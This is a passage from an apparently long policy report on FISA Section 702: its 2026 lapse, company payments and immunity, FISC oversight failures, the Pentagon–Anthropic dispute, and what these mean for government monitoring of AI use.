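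A developer's voluntary screening could still lead to a directive. If a misuse classifier flagged a foreigner abroad, and the developer could lawfully report him, the NSA could investigate and then send his account to the developer as a selector. The classifier's flag would have influenced whom the government targeted, even though the government had not ordered the screening. Because this route requires no new duty to monitor, it is a more realistic path from Section 702 to AI monitoring than a directive to scan everyone.

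### What remains after the repeal

The 2024 law was due to expire on 20 April 2026, and Congress extended it to 12 June. The day before the new deadline, the House was preparing to vote on another extension. CBS News' *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power* (2026) reported that the extension might fail because of an uproar over Bill Pulte, whom President Trump had appointed acting Director of National Intelligence. Section 702 lapsed the next day.

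Existing directives did not lapse with it. In March 2026 the FISC approved another year of collection, in an order the government has not published. The anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports the Brennan Center's calculation that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Until a directive expires, its recipient must obey it and keeps its legal immunity for doing so. According to the Congressional Research Service, the recipient can still challenge the directive in the FISC, and the court can still punish a refusal.

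Yahoo's case is also the precedent for enforcing directives after the law that authorized them has expired. The Protect America Act expired in February 2008, two months before the FISC ordered Yahoo to comply with directives issued under it. The court held that the directives remained in effect and that it could still enforce them. The Court of Review upheld the order without discussing that point.

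It is less clear whether the government can compel an AI company that had no directive when Section 702 lapsed. The transition rules preserve any "order, authorization, or directive" already issued. The government could argue that an authorisation still in force includes the power to send new directives, while the company could argue that only existing directives survived. No published ruling settles this. A company already under a directive has less room to object to new selectors, because it was told in its directive to expect them.

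If Congress does nothing before the remaining authority expires, the government will generally have to rely on ordinary FISA orders, which require a finding of probable cause for each target. It could still use those orders to obtain a foreign spy's conversations with an AI model. On 6 June Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked the administration to prepare for the lapse and, if necessary, to draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. An executive order would bring back some of the uncertainty of the years after 2001, because the power to compel companies under Section 702 came from Congress.

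Supporters of renewing Section 702 are trying to act before the new Congress meets in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, wants to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to move quickly. He expects waiting until his party takes control would produce "a very different 702".

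Twenty-seven groups asked congressional leaders on 12 November to keep renewal of Section 702 out of the defence bill, according to Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). They want Congress to debate changes openly, including a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages. Three senior officials, including the Attorney General, have written to Congress that delay would endanger lives at home and troops abroad. Whether the bill would include renewal was still undecided on 18 November, and the anoni.net community still considered it an open question on 4 December.

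For AI companies, the definition of a provider matters more than the dispute over warrants. H.R. 8035 would extend Section 702 unchanged, bringing back the broad 2024 definition, while S.3893 would narrow that definition. But even a return to the 2008 definition would probably leave cloud providers and most model developers covered, because they sell computer processing to the public.

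## Payment, legal immunity and the companies' willingness

Yahoo fought its directives in court, but by then AT&T had been giving the NSA access to its network for two decades, partly without any legal order. The NSA pays the companies that help it, and Congress has protected them from lawsuits. Critics suspect that the payments lead companies to cooperate more than the law requires.

### The partners and their budgets

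In August 2013 the *Washington Post* published figures from a classified budget that Edward Snowden had leaked. The NSA's Corporate Partner Access Project, which paid American telecom companies for access to their networks, had a yearly budget of $278 million, according to Nextgov's *The NSA Pays Some American Companies for Network Access* (2013). TahawulTech's *The NSA pays millions for US telecom access* reported that the money covered the equipment and service needed to intercept calls, emails and instant messages. The budget had been $394 million in fiscal 2011, so it fell by 29 per cent in two years.

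The budget did not name the companies. Two years later, reporters from ProPublica and the *New York Times* identified the most important ones from other documents in Snowden's collection. In *NSA Spying Relies on AT&T’s ‘Extreme Willingness to Help’*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues concluded that the FAIRVIEW programme was the NSA's partnership with AT&T, and that a smaller programme, STORMBREW, included Verizon.

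The evidence that AT&T was the company behind FAIRVIEW is strong. An NSA newsletter recorded that collection from a FAIRVIEW cable damaged in the 2011 Japanese earthquake resumed on 5 August. According to ProPublica's *A Trail of Evidence Leading to AT&T’s Partnership with the NSA*, only one damaged cable near Japan returned to service that day, and AT&T operated its American end. The documents also use a name for internet hubs that former AT&T employees recognised as company jargon. Several former intelligence officials confirmed the match. The reporters linked Verizon to STORMBREW partly through a map of a STORMBREW cable that had the same five Asian landing points as a cable Verizon operated.

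FAIRVIEW began in 1985. AT&T installed surveillance equipment in at least 17 of its internet hubs, far more than Verizon did, and its engineers were the first to try new NSA technology. The agency spent $188.9 million on FAIRVIEW in 2011, about twice what it spent on STORMBREW. If both sums came out of the $394 million, the two programmes accounted for nearly three-quarters of it.

AT&T was also useful to the NSA because it carried other companies' traffic. Large networks exchange traffic with one another, an arrangement called peering, so the agency could reach some customers' messages even if it had never dealt with their provider.

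According to a 2012 NSA presentation, the company often controlled its own sites and filtered communications before sending them to the NSA. This arrangement sometimes delayed new instructions. The presentation covers the partnerships in general, so it does not prove that every Upstream circuit worked this way.

### Required and voluntary help

The same companies helped the NSA under several legal authorities, and only some of these obliged them to.

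| What the NSA collected | Authority | Did the company have to help? |
|---|---|---|
| Messages of a target inside the United States | Individual FISA order | Yes |
| Messages of a chosen foreigner abroad, including those exchanged with Americans | Section 702 directive | Yes |
| Certain international messages, 2001 to January 2007 | The President's secret authorisation | No court had ordered it |
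| Messages between foreigners crossing American cables, in bulk | Presidential powers, outside FISA | No |

AT&T turned on a new collection system in September 2003, and in one of the system's first months the NSA received 400 billion records through FAIRVIEW of who had contacted whom. By 2013 the programme was processing 60 million emails between foreigners every day. Intelligence officials told Angwin and colleagues that companies provided such emails voluntarily, because domestic wiretapping laws did not cover them. An AT&T spokesman said the company volunteered information only when someone's life was in danger and time was short, but declined to elaborate. The reporters wrote that it was unclear whether the older arrangement had survived the Snowden disclosures.

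No public document shows how much of the $278 million paid for help the companies were required to give and how much paid for voluntary help. The money may have funded bulk collection that Section 702 never authorised as well as Upstream, although people sometimes quote the whole sum as the price of Upstream.

The NSA also kept its partners' identities secret, classifying them as "exceptionally controlled information", a restriction beyond ordinary top secrecy. While it held, this secrecy protected the companies from losing customers over their cooperation. ProPublica's *NSA Documents Suggest Close Relationship Between NSA, US Companies* reported that one document described at least one company as taking part in a "cooperative effort" to collect from wires inside the United States.

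### What the law offers in return

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 110–261* (2008), which created Section 702, requires the government to pay a company the prevailing rate for help under a directive. It also bars lawsuits against the company for giving that help. The prevailing rate could exceed the company's cost and so include a profit, but outsiders would need the invoices to tell whether it did.

Congress separately offered retroactive immunity to companies that had helped before there was a statute. By 2008 dozens of lawsuits accused them of taking part in the President's warrantless programme. FISA entitles a person whose communications are unlawfully intercepted to at least $1,000 in damages. If a million customers had each won that amount, the total would have been $1 billion, more than five times what the NSA spent on FAIRVIEW in 2011. The customers might well have lost, since the government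 wanted to keep the evidence secret. But defending the cases would have been expensive even if the companies had won, and Liu (2008) points out in *Retroactive Immunity Provided by the FISA Amendments Act of 2008* that immunity spares them that expense too.

The immunity works through a certificate. The Attorney General tells the court that the company's help fell into one of five categories, and the court must dismiss the suit if substantial evidence supports the certificate. According to U.S. Code's *Protection of Persons Assisting the Government*, the categories are:

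- help under a FISA court order;
- help under certain written certifications, including one from the Attorney General that the law required no warrant;
- help under a directive;
- help with the President's counterterrorism programme between 11 September 2001 and 17 January 2007, if the company had written assurance that the programme was lawful;
- no help at all.

If the Attorney General declares that disclosure would harm national security, the judge reads the certificate in private and cannot reveal which category applied. A company that refused to help and one that joined an unlawful programme would therefore receive the same public ruling. The law also bars states from investigating or penalising a company for helping.

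Supporters of immunity argued that companies had trusted official assurances in an emergency and that the government would need their help again. A U.S. Senate (2007) committee report had recommended narrow immunity for companies that had received such assurances. Opponents replied that a company should check whether a request is lawful, and would have less reason to do so if Congress forgave it afterwards. Valdivieso (2008) argued that Congress should instead reward companies for challenging unlawful directives.

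The opponents were right about the incentive, because a company that receives a doubtful request now knows that Congress has protected others in the same position. But the 2008 retroactive immunity has a fixed end date, so a company that helped with a new presidential programme could not rely on it. It would have to qualify under another of the five categories, most likely the Attorney General's written certification.

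Companies keep their legal immunity under existing directives despite the lapse of Section 702 in June 2026, when some commentators suggested that they might stop cooperating for fear of lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service explains that the repealed provisions continue to govern those directives, so the duty to compensate companies should also survive.

The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) concluded that companies had "zero incentive to stop cooperating", since obeying carried no legal risk and refusing could bring heavy daily fines. Senator Chuck Grassley was less confident, warning of "high-stakes litigation" and a real possibility that collection would stop for a time, News From The States reported. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, took a position between them, saying in Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*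 (2026) that the lapse was not a horrific risk but that Congress could have avoided it. Collection was still under way in early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, which fits the Brennan Center's forecast, although a company could have objected in secret.

### Qwest's refusal

The best-known refusal came from Qwest, a telephone company based in Denver. In May 2006 *USA Today* reported that the NSA had been gathering records of Americans' phone calls and that Qwest had declined to provide its own. The lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's former chief executive, confirmed the refusal. He said Nacchio had asked whether the government had a warrant or other legal authority, and had refused on learning that it did not. The request was for call records, so the refusal is evidence about the wider presidential programme, not about Upstream's filters.

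It is much less certain what Qwest lost by refusing. A jury convicted Nacchio of insider trading in 2007 for selling shares when he knew the company was in trouble. In court papers unsealed that October, he said that the NSA had made a proposal to him in February 2001, months before the September 11 attacks, and that Qwest lost expected government work after he turned it down. He wanted to use secret contracts to show that he had expected the company to do well.

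The judge limited Nacchio's use of classified evidence, so no jury decided whether his story was true. As a defendant, he also had an obvious reason to tell it. Prosecutors had grounds for investigating Qwest that were unrelated to the NSA, because the company had overstated its revenue by billions of dollars. His refusal to cooperate with the NSA is well supported, but the claims that the agency withdrew contracts in revenge, or that the prosecution was a punishment, remain unproven.

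Qwest could refuse because it had received a request and not a court order. Yahoo, which had directives, faced contempt when it held out.

### Whether the money bought cooperation

The sums were small for the companies concerned. AT&T's revenue in 2011 was about $126.7 billion, so even if the NSA had paid it everything it spent on FAIRVIEW, the payments would have been:

$188.9 million ÷ $126.7 billion ≈ 0.15 per cent

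A small share of revenue can still matter to the department that earns it. But the timing also counts against payment as the main motive. The NSA's budget for its partners fell between 2011 and 2013, yet Verizon expanded its help in March 2013, when it began providing the contents of foreigners' emails in transit. We would expect a similar decline in the budget if spending rose when the NSA installed equipment and fell afterwards.

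Cost recovery explains the payments to PRISM companies fairly well. After the FISC's 2011 ruling, the government repeatedly extended its certifications while it revised its procedures, and each extension meant more work for the companies. *NSA Paid Millions to Cover Prism Compliance Costs for Tech Companies* (MacAskill, 2013) reported that the NSA covered the cost of this work, which ran to millions of dollars. The companies were already legally obliged to help, so the agency did not need to buy their consent.

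Legal duty and immunity are therefore enough to explain the companies' cooperation under Section 702. They cannot explain why AT&T began handing over calls and emails "within days" of the President's authorisation in October 2001, while MCI, a competitor that Verizon later bought, took until February 2002. The 2008 immunity did not exist yet, and both companies had the same official assurances available. Legal duty and immunity also cannot explain why AT&T provided foreigners' emails for years before Verizon did.

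The difference seems to come from the companies themselves. AT&T had worked with the NSA for much longer, and one document reminded agency staff visiting its sites to be polite because "This is a partnership, not a contractual relationship." Patriotism after the attacks may have played a part, as may the hope of other government business. The documents don't distinguish between these motives. Payment probably wasn't the reason the companies agreed, but made cooperation easier by removing a cost that managers might otherwise have objected to.

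Nextgov also relays the argument that paying companies gives an agency a reason not to ask for too much, because it expects a bill. A large budget weakens that restraint, and the NSA's budget was secret, so the public could not object to the spending.

### Who would pay for monitoring AI

Companies have so far paid for AI monitoring themselves, as banks do for checks on their customers. Data centres and exporters pay to investigate ownership under the November 2026 chip rule, and developers pay for the misuse classifiers they run voluntarily. A developer that received a Section 702 directive would be entitled to compensation, but only for helping to collect a target's messages, not for screening everyone else's.

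An unfunded duty has the opposite effect from the one Nextgov describes, because an agency that receives reports free has little reason to ask for fewer, even if most are false alarms. The costs would also burden small cloud providers more than Amazon or Microsoft, because checking a thousand customers takes much the same legal and technical staff as checking ten thousand. Paying per report would be even worse, because it would reward companies for reporting doubtful cases. Reimbursing documented costs from a published budget would avoid that reward and still make the agency choose what to ask for.

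Immunity could have a stronger effect than payment. S.5061 would protect companies that share threat information with the NSA, and a separate Senate draft would make AI companies liable for failing to take reasonable care. If Congress passed both, a developer could face a lawsuit for missing a dangerous user but not for reporting a harmless one in good faith. Its lawyers would advise it to report whenever in doubt. Congress could correct this by limiting immunity to reports that a trained person had reviewed, or by letting wrongly reported customers recover compensation from the government.

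Government contracts give officials another form of influence. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion until mid-2028. The NSA has its own cloud contract with Amazon, worth up to $10 billion, so it is a major customer of a company that could receive its selectors.

These contracts are large, but the companies do not depend on them. If the four companies split the Pentagon's full $9 billion equally over five and a half years, each would get about $410 million a year, less than 0.4 per cent of Amazon's 2024 cloud revenue of $107.6 billion. The government's influence therefore depends more on whether it can also affect a company's other customers.

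### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon used that kind of influence against Anthropic in 2026. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic then sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. When negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their Pentagon work.

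The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. The judge considered it unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continuing to build Claude into its systems was a security risk (quoted in Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The ruling rests on a procurement law that lets the department act immediately on urgent national-security grounds.

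Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that he did not give the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

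Anthropic's case is much better evidence of government leverage than Qwest's, because the Pentagon acted openly and two courts have examined its reasons. It also shows that a large developer can resist, since Anthropic kept to its conditions, paid for two lawsuits and won one of them. A start-up whose main customers were defence contractors might have given in before reaching court.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, however, was about what the military could do with a product it was buying, and the Pentagon was not asking for customers' conversations. The only surveillance issue was Anthropic's objection to the government using Claude to monitor Americans. That objection gives little indication of whether Anthropic would help find a customer planning an attack, and the company already screens its users for dangerous requests.

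Anthropic could legally turn down the Pentagon's terms, though it risked losing business. Under a Section 702 directive, it would have to help or face contempt, and it would argue its case before a secret court instead of in public. The Pentagon dispute is more relevant to voluntary monitoring. If officials asked a developer to report suspicious customers when no law required it, the developer could refuse, but it would have to consider what the government might do to the rest of its business.

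## How the secret court and other overseers checked the programme

A company under a directive sees only its own part of the collection, and the people whose messages cross the cables see none of it. Lawsuits in open court also failed, so checking Upstream fell mainly to the FISC and an oversight board. The FISC forced large changes in 2011 and 2017, but the faults were already old both times because the judges knew only what the government had told them.

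### What the court reviews

Each yearly certification comes with rules for choosing targets, rules for searching stored messages, and minimisation procedures, which limit how long the agencies can keep Americans' information and who they can share it with. A judge reviews all these rules, but not the individual targets.

The judge also considers whether the agencies have followed their rules. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2017), Judge Rosemary Collyer wrote that she had examined the quarterly compliance reports and separate notices of violations that the government had written since the last approval. *FISA Violations*, a summary of problems the court has identified, points out that the court has "no independent means to verify compliance".

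Usually only government lawyers and any independent adviser the judge appoints appear before the court. The 2024 law requires at least one adviser in every yearly review, unless the judge finds this inappropriate or too slow. The court appointed advisers in all these reviews through 2025, according to a staff report that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board issued in April 2026. Congressional leaders and some of their staff may now attend hearings, but the Justice Department's rules forbid them to take notes and limit what they can tell colleagues.

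The court sometimes rejects government requests. ODNI (2025) disclosed that in January 2025 the court rejected a surveillance technique the government wanted to use under an ordinary FISA order. The next month it approved the drug trade as a new topic for Section 702 but rejected the NSA's and CIA's rules for handling and searching the collected messages. The statute sets a stricter test for information about Americans, which the agencies can treat as foreign intelligence only if it is necessary for protecting the country. The judge found that the proposed rules ignored this test. They could have let through evidence of ordinary drug crimes. The agencies rewrote the rules within weeks, and the court approved them in April. It also demanded random samples of the agencies' searches, with the written reason for each.

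### The 2011 ruling

In April 2011 the government asked for a routine renewal of the court's approval. On 2 May, in a letter of "clarification", it told the court for the first time that Upstream collected whole transactions, including messages unrelated to any target. The NSA had been doing this since before the court first approved Section 702 collection in 2008. The court had given every approval since then on the assumption that the equipment picked out individual messages.

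Judge John Bates sent the government written questions on 9 May and more in June. On 8 July he told senior Justice Department officials that he still had serious concerns. The NSA delivered its hand-checked sample in August, and Bates held a hearing in September. He extended the 30-day deadline for his decision three times and ruled on 3 October. The NSA kept collecting throughout, because the statute allows collection to continue while a renewal is under review.

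Bates accepted the targeting procedures but held that the minimisation procedures, as the NSA applied them to bundles of messages, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The agency could keep an American's unrelated messages for up to five years and made little effort to find and remove them. His objection did not affect PRISM or the collection of telephone calls.

The government had 30 days to correct the fault or stop that part of the collection. It proposed to separate the riskiest bundles from the rest and to keep Upstream's internet messages for two years instead of five. The court approved the new rules on 30 November. Bates had also warned that FISA makes it a crime for officials to use information they know came from unauthorised surveillance. In 2012 the NSA deleted the Upstream data it had collected under the old rules.

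In a footnote, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court called the disclosure "the third instance in less than three years" of a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection programme. One earlier case concerned Americans' phone records, which the NSA collected in bulk under a different law. In March 2009, the court found that the government had misdescribed the NSA's searches of those records since May 2006. Bates did not find that anyone had lied about Upstream, and the government had itself sent the letter disclosing the problem. But even careful review by three judges would have been ineffective while the description they relied on was wrong.

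### The improper searches of 2016

The 2011 package also let NSA analysts use Americans' names and email addresses to search most of the messages stored under Section 702, but not Upstream data.

Analysts broke that rule. The NSA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reported on the problem in January 2016. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the improper searches were "widespread at all periods of review", though the court blacked out the numbers before releasing its opinion.

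The government applied for its yearly renewal on 26 September 2016. At a compliance hearing on 4 October, officials did not mention the inspector general's findings to the court. They disclosed them on 24 October and followed up in writing on 26 October, the day the court's decision was due. At a hearing that day, Collyer blamed the delay on an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA.

ODNI's *Release of the FISC Opinion Approving the 2016 Section 702 Certifications* gives a milder account, describing the searches as inadvertent and the October disclosure as additional information about incidents the government had already reported. The two accounts are compatible because the court had heard about some mistakes but not their full extent. ODNI still acknowledges that the court considered the searches "a very serious Fourth Amendment issue" until the NSA fixed the problem.

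Collyer withheld approval for six months. She was not satisfied with the NSA's explanation in early January, and when the government asked for an extension to 26 May, she granted one only to 28 April. In March the NSA offered to give up "abouts" collection and to delete the vast majority of its stored Upstream internet messages, including many to and from targets. She approved the revised programme on 26 April 2017.

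The same ruling lifted the ban on searching Upstream data for Americans, because it found that messages collected under the new rules posed less risk. *The Problems with Rosemary Collyer’s Shitty Upstream 702 Opinion* objected strongly, although emptywheel, who wrote it, thinks better of the FISC than most civil libertarians do. emptywheel also faulted Collyer for not appointing an adviser and for imposing no consequences. The complaint about the adviser is persuasive, because the government was asking to relax a rule it had just admitted breaking. The complaint about consequences is weaker, because the NSA lost a form of collection and years of stored intelligence, which is a considerable consequence even if no official was punished.

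### Why open courts never ruled on Upstream

An ordinary court can hear a case only if the person suing has standing, which requires a concrete injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups argued that they regularly spoke to people abroad whom the government would probably target. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they lacked standing. It said they had to show that interception was "certainly impending", and found that their argument relied on too many guesses about whom the government would target and which law it would use.

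The majority said the law could be tested in other ways, because the FISC reviewed the programme, companies could challenge directives, and the government had said it would notify criminal defendants before using evidence from Section 702. But prosecutors did not begin notifying defendants whose evidence came indirectly from Section 702 until October 2013. Three federal appeals courts have since upheld the incidental collection of Americans' messages, according to the oversight board's staff. None of those rulings settled whether the government may scan everyone's traffic on a cable.

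The Snowden disclosures gave later plaintiffs better evidence. The Wikimedia Foundation sued in 2015, arguing that its traffic was so large and widely spread that the NSA must have copied some of it. In 2021 two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel agreed that it had enough evidence of standing to go to trial. But a different pair of judges on the same panel ended the case under the state-secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence that would harm national security. They reasoned that the NSA could not defend itself without revealing how Upstream worked. Wikimedia wanted a judge to examine the secret evidence in private, but the panel held that FISA did not provide for this in its case. In 2023 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

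*Jewel v. NSA*, which EFF brought in 2008 for a group of AT&T customers, lasted longer and also failed. The trial judge dismissed it on grounds of both standing and state secrets. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2021 because the customers had not produced enough evidence that the NSA had intercepted their own messages, despite Mark Klein's testimony about the split cable. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2022, nearly 14 years after it began.

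The government had a legitimate reason for secrecy in these cases, since foreign spies would avoid a particular circuit if it were confirmed to be tapped. But that secrecy has meant that no open court has decided whether Upstream's scanning is constitutional. The only judges who have examined it closely did so in secret, usually after hearing only the government's side.

### What the oversight board found, and what is left of it

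The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had no members in 2011, so it played no part in that year's dispute. Its first report on Section 702, in 2014, found the core of the programme lawful. The board considered it reasonable under the Fourth Amendment to target particular foreigners abroad under rules approved by the court. It was more cautious about "abouts" collection, concluding only that the statute could permissibly be read to allow it. Two of the five members wanted the FISC to approve searches for Americans' messages, but the majority did not recommend requiring this.

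By 2023 the majority had changed. All five members still thought the programme valuable and agreed on keeping Section 702, but they disagreed about what officials could do with the messages after collecting them. Three wanted the FISC to approve each search term that identified an American. The other two rejected that proposal because they feared it would slow urgent investigations and make agents stop searching.

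In early 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. One Republican, Beth Williams, remained, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). A federal court ruled the dismissals unlawful and ordered reinstatement. The government appealed, and by April 2026 the appeals court was waiting for the Supreme Court to decide a related case (Cato Institute, 2026).

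No quorum of the board ever voted on the findings of the April 2026 staff report, although the full board had approved the project in December 2024. The Cato Institute calls the report a "solo publication" by Williams. It is still useful, because the staff had access to classified material and the report contains many details that the agencies had not published. But it relies on the government's statements to the staff as evidence that "abouts" collection had not resumed and that the government was keeping its promise to apply the 2024 provider definition narrowly. In 2014 the board had explained how Upstream worked, but in 2026 it did not publicly re-examine the system's equipment or filters.

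### The unpublished opinion of March 2026

The most recent dispute concerns filters that analysts use on stored messages. Since 2014 an FBI system had let staff narrow search results by choosing a "participant" from a list of people in contact with a target. Justice Department reviewers noticed this in August 2024. In February 2025 the department decided that each choice was a new search, so it needed the approvals and records that the law requires when an American is involved. The FBI switched the filter off, then restored it with the required steps.

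The board's staff judged the privacy risk to be small because the filtered results almost always came from messages the first search had already found. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) replies that nobody counted or audited these searches, so the FBI's published totals and compliance rates for 2024 are incomplete. Both points are sound. The harm may well have been slight, but nobody can measure it without records.

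On 17 March 2026 the FISC approved the current year of collection but found problems with filtering tools. Its opinion is unpublished, so the public knows the contents only through press reports. The Brennan Center's summary of those reports says that the FBI had been using a similar tool, apparently with the Justice Department's approval this time, and that the NSA and CIA also had such tools. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) warns against confusing this opinion with a different secret interpretation of Section 702 that Senator Ron Wyden wants declassified.

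The government is supposed to review significant FISC opinions and publish them within 180 days. The deadline for this opinion was 13 September, and *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported eleven days later that it was still secret. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee had asked for it in the spring, according to the Congressional Research Service. In October, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by 6 November (VPNLab.io, *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling*, 2026). EPIC sued for the opinion on 24 November. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that it was still unpublished on 4 December, 82 days after the deadline.

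Laperruque (2026) argues in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the administration is breaking the law to hide misconduct. Outsiders can't easily prove the motive, since declassifying an opinion about search tools may take time. But the government met the deadline the year before. By ODNI's dates, it published the February 2025 refusal after 180 days and the March 2025 approval after 178.

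### How weak the oversight was

Critics often call the oversight of Section 702 weak, while the government describes it as among the strictest in the world. Judges twice refused to approve Upstream until the NSA changed it, so the court did constrain the programme. The NSA's compliance rate for targeting was at least 99.82 per cent from mid-2021 to late 2024. This rate measures how well analysts followed the targeting rules, so it would not have revealed the 2011 equipment fault.

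The recurring weakness was that the court found out late.

| Problem | When it began | When the court learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| False description of phone-record searches | May 2006 | By March 2009 |
| Upstream's collection of whole transactions | Before the first approval in 2008 | May 2011 |
| Banned searches of Upstream data | Unclear, but the NSA's inspector general had reported them by January 2016 | Full extent in October 2016 |
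| FBI filter that ran unrecorded searches | 2014, before the 2018 law on recording searches | February 2025 |

Internal checking worked for at least the last two problems. The NSA's inspector general discovered the banned searches, and Justice Department reviewers discovered the FBI's filter, although they took ten years to notice it. In 2016 the problem was in reporting the findings to the court. An agency that needs a judge's approval every year has a reason to delay reporting a problem until it also has a solution.

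### What AI rules would add and remove

The Commerce Department invited public comment on both its 2024 proposal and its November 2026 chip rule, so cloud providers and developers can read the text, point out where it misdescribes their technology, and debate it publicly. Nobody outside the Upstream programme was allowed to know what its equipment collected. If outsiders had known, an engineer who understood how webmail bundles messages could have warned the FISC about Upstream's main fault in 2011.

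The public process has little legal protection. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary laws on public comment and court review. Commerce can therefore change the chip rule without seeking public comment, and a company that thinks the change unreasonable has few grounds to sue, other than that it is unconstitutional or exceeds the department's powers.

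Under the Commerce rules, no judge would approve a report on an individual customer in advance. Section 702 did not require a judge to approve individual targets either, but it did provide for a yearly court review. Losing that review matters more, because no court would regularly check what officials did with cloud providers' reports. If the department kept for twenty years the name of every customer who matched a "high-risk" profile, a judge might never hear about it.

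Companies could establish standing to sue more easily, since a provider that has to file reports can show what the duty costs it. A customer would face much the same difficulty as the plaintiffs in *Clapper*. Banks, the model for the know-your-customer proposals, are barred from telling clients that they have reported them as suspicious. If Congress copied that ban for AI, a researcher whose account had been reported by mistake would not know there was anything to challenge. The ban is useful because a warning could help a real attacker destroy evidence, but it could lapse after a fixed period unless an investigator showed a continuing need.

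### Which remedies would have helped

The court hears better arguments when an adviser opposes the government. In 2025 advisers warned that using drug-trade intelligence to vet travellers could expose more information about Americans, and the government limited how it shared that information. But advisers work from the government's filings, so one appointed in 2010 would have read the same mistaken description of Upstream as the judge. AI reporting rules provide no hearing where an adviser could argue, so Congress would first have to create one, perhaps a yearly review of what companies must report and how agencies may use it.

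Published definitions would help companies and users most. A cloud provider cannot challenge a duty that depends on a secret reading of the law. Publishing the legal definition of reportable conduct would tell serious attackers little, since they already know that designing a nerve agent is forbidden. The usual objection, that attackers would study the text and avoid detection, is a good reason to keep a misuse classifier's exact settings secret.

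Making the government publish is difficult. FISC opinions become public only when the executive branch agrees to remove the redactions. Americans for Prosperity complains about this in *Unlikely allies ask U.S. Supreme Court to hear case on “secret law”*. The Supreme Court declined in 2021 to decide whether the public has a right to see the opinions. The missed deadline in September had no automatic consequence. A stronger rule would bar the government from relying on an interpretation in court, or from seeking a renewal, until it had published at least a summary.

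Independent audits address late knowledge most directly. They also need not be large. Suppose that 1 per cent of the reports about AI users were wrong. The chance that an auditor would check 300 reports at random and find no mistakes is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

A sample of 300 reports with no errors would therefore be fairly good evidence that the error rate was below 1 per cent, provided the auditor could tell a wrong report from a right one. Checking for dangerous conversations that the filter missed is much harder. If 100 conversations in a billion were dangerous, a random sample as large as the NSA's in 2011 would contain, on average, 0.005 of them. Auditors would have to test the filter with invented attacks instead.

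The auditor should send findings to the court or regulator at the same time as to the agency. The NSA's inspector general found the banned searches more than nine months before the court learned their extent, and such a rule would have removed most of that delay. The audit reduces privacy because someone outside the company has to read customers' conversations, but a few hundred conversations a year is a small number compared with the million false alarms a filter might produce.

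A sunset date makes officials return to Congress and explain what they have done. Lawmakers used the renewals of 2018 and 2024 to restrict "abouts" collection and then ban it. But they renewed Section 702 without any changes in December 2012, while Bates's ruling was still secret. Senator Mark Warner wants Congress to restore the law before January (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*), and it could again do so without changes.

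Meeting the 180-day deadline for publishing the March opinion would not have ensured that it informed the original debate, because Section 702 was first due to expire on 20 April 2026, nearly five months before that deadline. In an AI monitoring law, Congress could require the latest audit and any court rulings to be published at least three months before the law expires, with a short automatic extension if they were late. The extension would keep a useful programme running, but it should be available only once, or an agency could prolong its own powers by withholding the documents.

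## Constitutional limits on compelling providers to search customers' AI use

The government defended Upstream as surveillance of foreigners abroad, whom the Fourth Amendment generally does not protect. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress restated in 2024 that officials need an individual court order based on probable cause to target an American for foreign intelligence. A filter on everyone who uses an AI model would search Americans directly, including those who had never written to a foreign target, so a law requiring one would need a different constitutional defence.

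### How courts have treated Section 702

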